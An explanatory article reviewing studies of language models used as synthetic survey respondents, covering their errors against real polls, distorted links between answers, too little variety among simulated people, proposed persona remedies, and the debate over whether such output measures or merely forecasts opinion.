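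An earlier test by the same researchers suggests that familiar questions make synthetic samples look more accurate than they are. In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, Morris, Leff and Enns report that the THESEUS system came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of President Trump but missed by as much as 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. Increasing the number of simulated people from 500 to 5,000 reduced the error only from 6.8 to 6.7 points, because a larger sample reduces sampling noise but not the model's bias.

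Companies that sell digital twins report better results. StatSocial's *How Accurate Are AI Surveys?* gives an average error of 3.3 points for its own twins on "core behavioral surveys" covering shopping, sports, health and similar subjects. That would be accurate enough for many commercial uses. However, only 48 percent of its roughly 40 validation surveys had an error below 5 points, so the core surveys were easier than the rest.

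### Better results on instant noodles

A consumer experiment from outside the industry produced a favourable result. *Beyond Averages* (Moon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models against unpublished data from 2010, which the models are unlikely to have seen in training. South Korean shoppers had considered three brands of instant noodles under 12 promotions, such as a coupon or a free gift for one brand. The researchers gave the models the same promotions and a range of demographic profiles.

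On brand choice, the best model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, had an average Jensen-Shannon divergence of 0.014 from the human answers. Pooling the human answers over all 12 promotions and using the result as the prediction for every promotion gave 0.074. The model therefore predicted how promotions change people's choices, without using any human answers. Four other models also beat the pooled answers, but GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did not.

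The models were much worse at predicting how many packs people would buy. The pooled human answers had a Wasserstein distance of 0.641 packs, compared with 1.467 for the best model. Four models predicted a purchase under every promotion. The models' success on brand choice may depend on the prompt, which names the promoted brand and so strongly hints at which brand will gain. Asking the models to reason before answering made their distributions less accurate.

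These comparisons are between groups who saw different promotions. They show that a model can predict how the average shopper reacts to a coupon, but not whether it can predict which shoppers will use one.

### Links between answers

Many uses of a simulated population depend on which answers occur together. To estimate how many households are financially vulnerable, for instance, a researcher may need the share with both credit-card debt and a car loan. In the data Wu and Xiao used, the separate shares for each kind of debt would allow this overlap to be anywhere from 0 to 40.6 percent, and the real figure was 28.0 percent.

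Wu and Xiao tested the decision model Jev on 20 two-option items from five American Trends Panel surveys. They asked it for the probability that a randomly chosen respondent gave each answer, first with no other information and then with one of the respondent's other answers. Without the other answer, Jev's estimates varied in accuracy. It estimated that 32.0 percent had medical debt, and the actual share was 30.0 percent. But it estimated that 57.0 percent considered men and women similar in their approach to parenting, when 33.5 percent did.

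Adding another of a person's answers often improved the Brier score. On four items about the economy, knowing whether a person considered the US economic system fair lowered the average score by 0.042 compared with giving everyone Jev's mean forecast, so that answer helped predict individual responses.

The links between answers were still often wrong. Wu and Xiao measured these links with the odds ratio. If 60 percent of one group and 40 percent of another agree with a statement, the odds of agreeing are 1.5 and 0.67, so the odds ratio is 2.25. A ratio of 1 means the answers are unrelated, and a ratio below 1 means people who give one answer are less likely to give the other.

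| Known answer and predicted answer | Odds ratio among people | Odds ratio from Jev |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness of the economic system; corporate profits | 6.68 | 9.90 |
| Fairness of the economic system; labour unions | 2.78 | 2.70 |
| Race relations in 2050; public education in 2050 | 7.50 | 2.58 |
| Traditional values; similarity of men and women (two items) | 0.59 and 0.48 | 0.051 and 0.046 |

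For corporate profits, the Brier score improved by 0.074 even though Jev overstated the link. A simple example shows how this can happen. If 60 percent of one group and 40 percent of another equally large group agree, forecasting 50 percent for everyone has a Brier score of 0.50. Forecasting 68 and 32 percent scores slightly better, at 0.493, but doubles the odds ratio from 2.25 to 4.5. As with squared error, the advantage disappears only when the predicted gap is twice the real one.

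Jev exceeded that limit on the question of whether men and women have similar abilities at work. Among men who said traditional values describe them well, 56 percent considered the sexes similar, compared with 78 percent of other men. Jev's figures were 16 and 81 percent, a gap about three times as large as the real one. Giving Jev the person's answer about traditional values worsened its Brier score on this question.

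Errors accumulate when a model answers a whole questionnaire and predicts each answer from its own earlier ones. With this method, Jev put the share of people with both credit-card debt and a car loan at 16.1 percent, 12 points too low. Question order also affected the results. In the two cases where Wu and Xiao reversed it, the simulated populations differed by a total variation of 8.8 and 11.9 percent.

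Comparing the populations simulated under the two orders is a check that needs no human answers to the questions being generated. If the two populations differ by 11.9 percent, at least one must differ from the real population by at least half of that, about 6 percent, whatever the real population looks like. Passing the check proves little, because both orders could share the same error.

Wu and Xiao picked their items by hand and tested one version of one model, so their results show that these errors occur but not how often. But the same problem affects other models. In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT adopt different personas and rate each persona's feelings towards 11 social and political groups. The average ratings were close to those in the American National Election Studies, but the results of regressions on the simulated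 answers often differed significantly from those of the same regressions on real answers.

### Too little variety

Bisbee and colleagues also found that the simulated ratings varied less than the real ones. Verasight's *Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?* identifies answer options that more than 5 percent of people chose but fewer than 1 percent of synthetic respondents did.

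People's answers vary both between personas and among people with the same persona. A model can reproduce or even exaggerate the variation between personas while losing most of the variation within them. Bang and colleagues measured the spread of answers within each US party on a 14-item political survey. The spread was 91 percent of the human spread for Qwen3.8-27B, 56 percent for Gemma 4 and 41 percent for GPT-6.1 Sol.

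The simulated people were also too consistent across issues. Their opinions on unrelated subjects, such as climate policy and care for veterans, were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated as real people's. Nearly all of them followed a consistent ideology, whereas political scientists have long known that most citizens form their opinions issue by issue and that only the politically engaged tend to be ideologically consistent.

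Common remedies include raising the temperature, telling the model that people hold mixed views, and adding a life story to the persona. These lower the correlations, but mainly by making the answers more random. Adding noise until it makes up half the variance of each answer cuts a correlation of 0.40 to 0.20 without making anyone's views more realistic. Asking the same simulated people again reveals the noise. In the 14-item survey, real respondents crossed the scale's midpoint in 8.1 percent of cases when asked again after ten days. With these remedies, Qwen's simulated people did so in 15 to 18 percent.

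Bang and colleagues' alternative, Latent-Predisposition Personas, gives each simulated person lasting differences from others in the same party:

1. The persona gets a random level of interest in politics: high for 25 percent of people, medium for 35 percent and low for 40 percent.
2. It gets a random rating of how important each of six values is, including tradition, security and personal success.
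3. On each issue, it may state that the person is more liberal or more conservative than most people with similar politics. These departures are common for people with little interest in politics and absent for those with a lot.
4. The researchers make each answer distribution sharper, so that the same persona answers more consistently, and then adjust the distributions to match the real answer shares within each party.

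One invented Democrat, for example, rarely follows politics and is somewhat more conservative than similar people on climate change but noticeably more liberal on regulating banks.

With Qwen, these personas changed sides in 7.4 percent of cases, close to the human rate. The error in their correlations was 1.68, compared with 1.10 between two human samples. When the researchers made the other kinds of persona similarly stable, those personas had errors of 2.24 to 2.54. Replacing the added traits with hobbies and daily routines raised the error to 2.10, so the content of the traits mattered.

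The remedy worked less well elsewhere. Gemma's simulated people became too stable, changing sides in only 0.4 percent of cases. For GPT-6.1 Sol, telling it that people hold mixed views gave more realistic correlations than the remedy did when the researchers matched answer shares within parties. Simulated people still overreacted to the wording of news stories. The average effect on real people was 0.10 standard deviations, compared with 0.64 for Qwen's ordinary personas and 0.39 to 0.48 for the new ones.

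More realistic variety can make individual forecasts worse. In the 60–40 example, suppose a random trait raises the forecast probability of yes to 0.90 for half the people and lowers it to 0.30 for the rest. The average is still 0.60, and the simulated people differ consistently from one another. But the trait is unrelated to the real respondents' answers, so the Brier score rises from 0.48 to 0.66.

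### Measurement or forecast?

Some critics think the comparison with polls is confused. In *Frontiers in Making up People*, notes from a graduate seminar on forecasting, Recht (2026) asks whether polls are measurements or forecasts. A measurement has to be tied to something that exists and can be quantified. A forecast predicts an outcome that has not happened yet, such as the number of ballots for a candidate. Economists and political scientists already forecast elections from economic growth and presidential approval without talking to voters, and there is nothing wrong with that. But such a forecast, however accurate, does not measure public opinion.

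*AI polls are fake polls*, an article on Nate Silver's site, makes a similar argument. It describes polling as collecting new data, which someone may or may not use to make a prediction. It also quotes Ben Warner, a co-founder of the simulation company Electric Twin, who says the company's task is to use data on, say, 5,000 people to predict how they would respond to another question. By that description, its product is a forecast. Pew Research Center accepts that AI may get better at imitating people's answers, but considers asking real people a core point of polling.

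A survey can reveal an unexpected change in opinion, while a model can only infer one from its training data and its prompt. The THESEUS results fit this, since the errors were small on questions that pollsters ask constantly and large on new topics.

Recht also asks which sample is right when Pew's synthetic and human samples disagree, because pollsters adjust their raw data with statistical models too. An election eventually provides an answer, but most attitudes have no equivalent of a ballot count, so synthetic surveys about them can only be checked against other surveys.

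Recht calls language models "excellent" for prediction and cites new research by Eva Vivalt on forecasting the results of randomised trials. Those results describe groups, so forecasting them doesn't show that a model can predict individuals. Recht also notes that the simulated people within a demographic category show no diversity, and asks whether the model or the questions are at fault.

The model's task is easier to describe in individual prediction, where it forecasts the answer a respondent recorded. That answer is a definite event, whether or not it reflects a lasting opinion, so a proper score can test the probability the model gave it.
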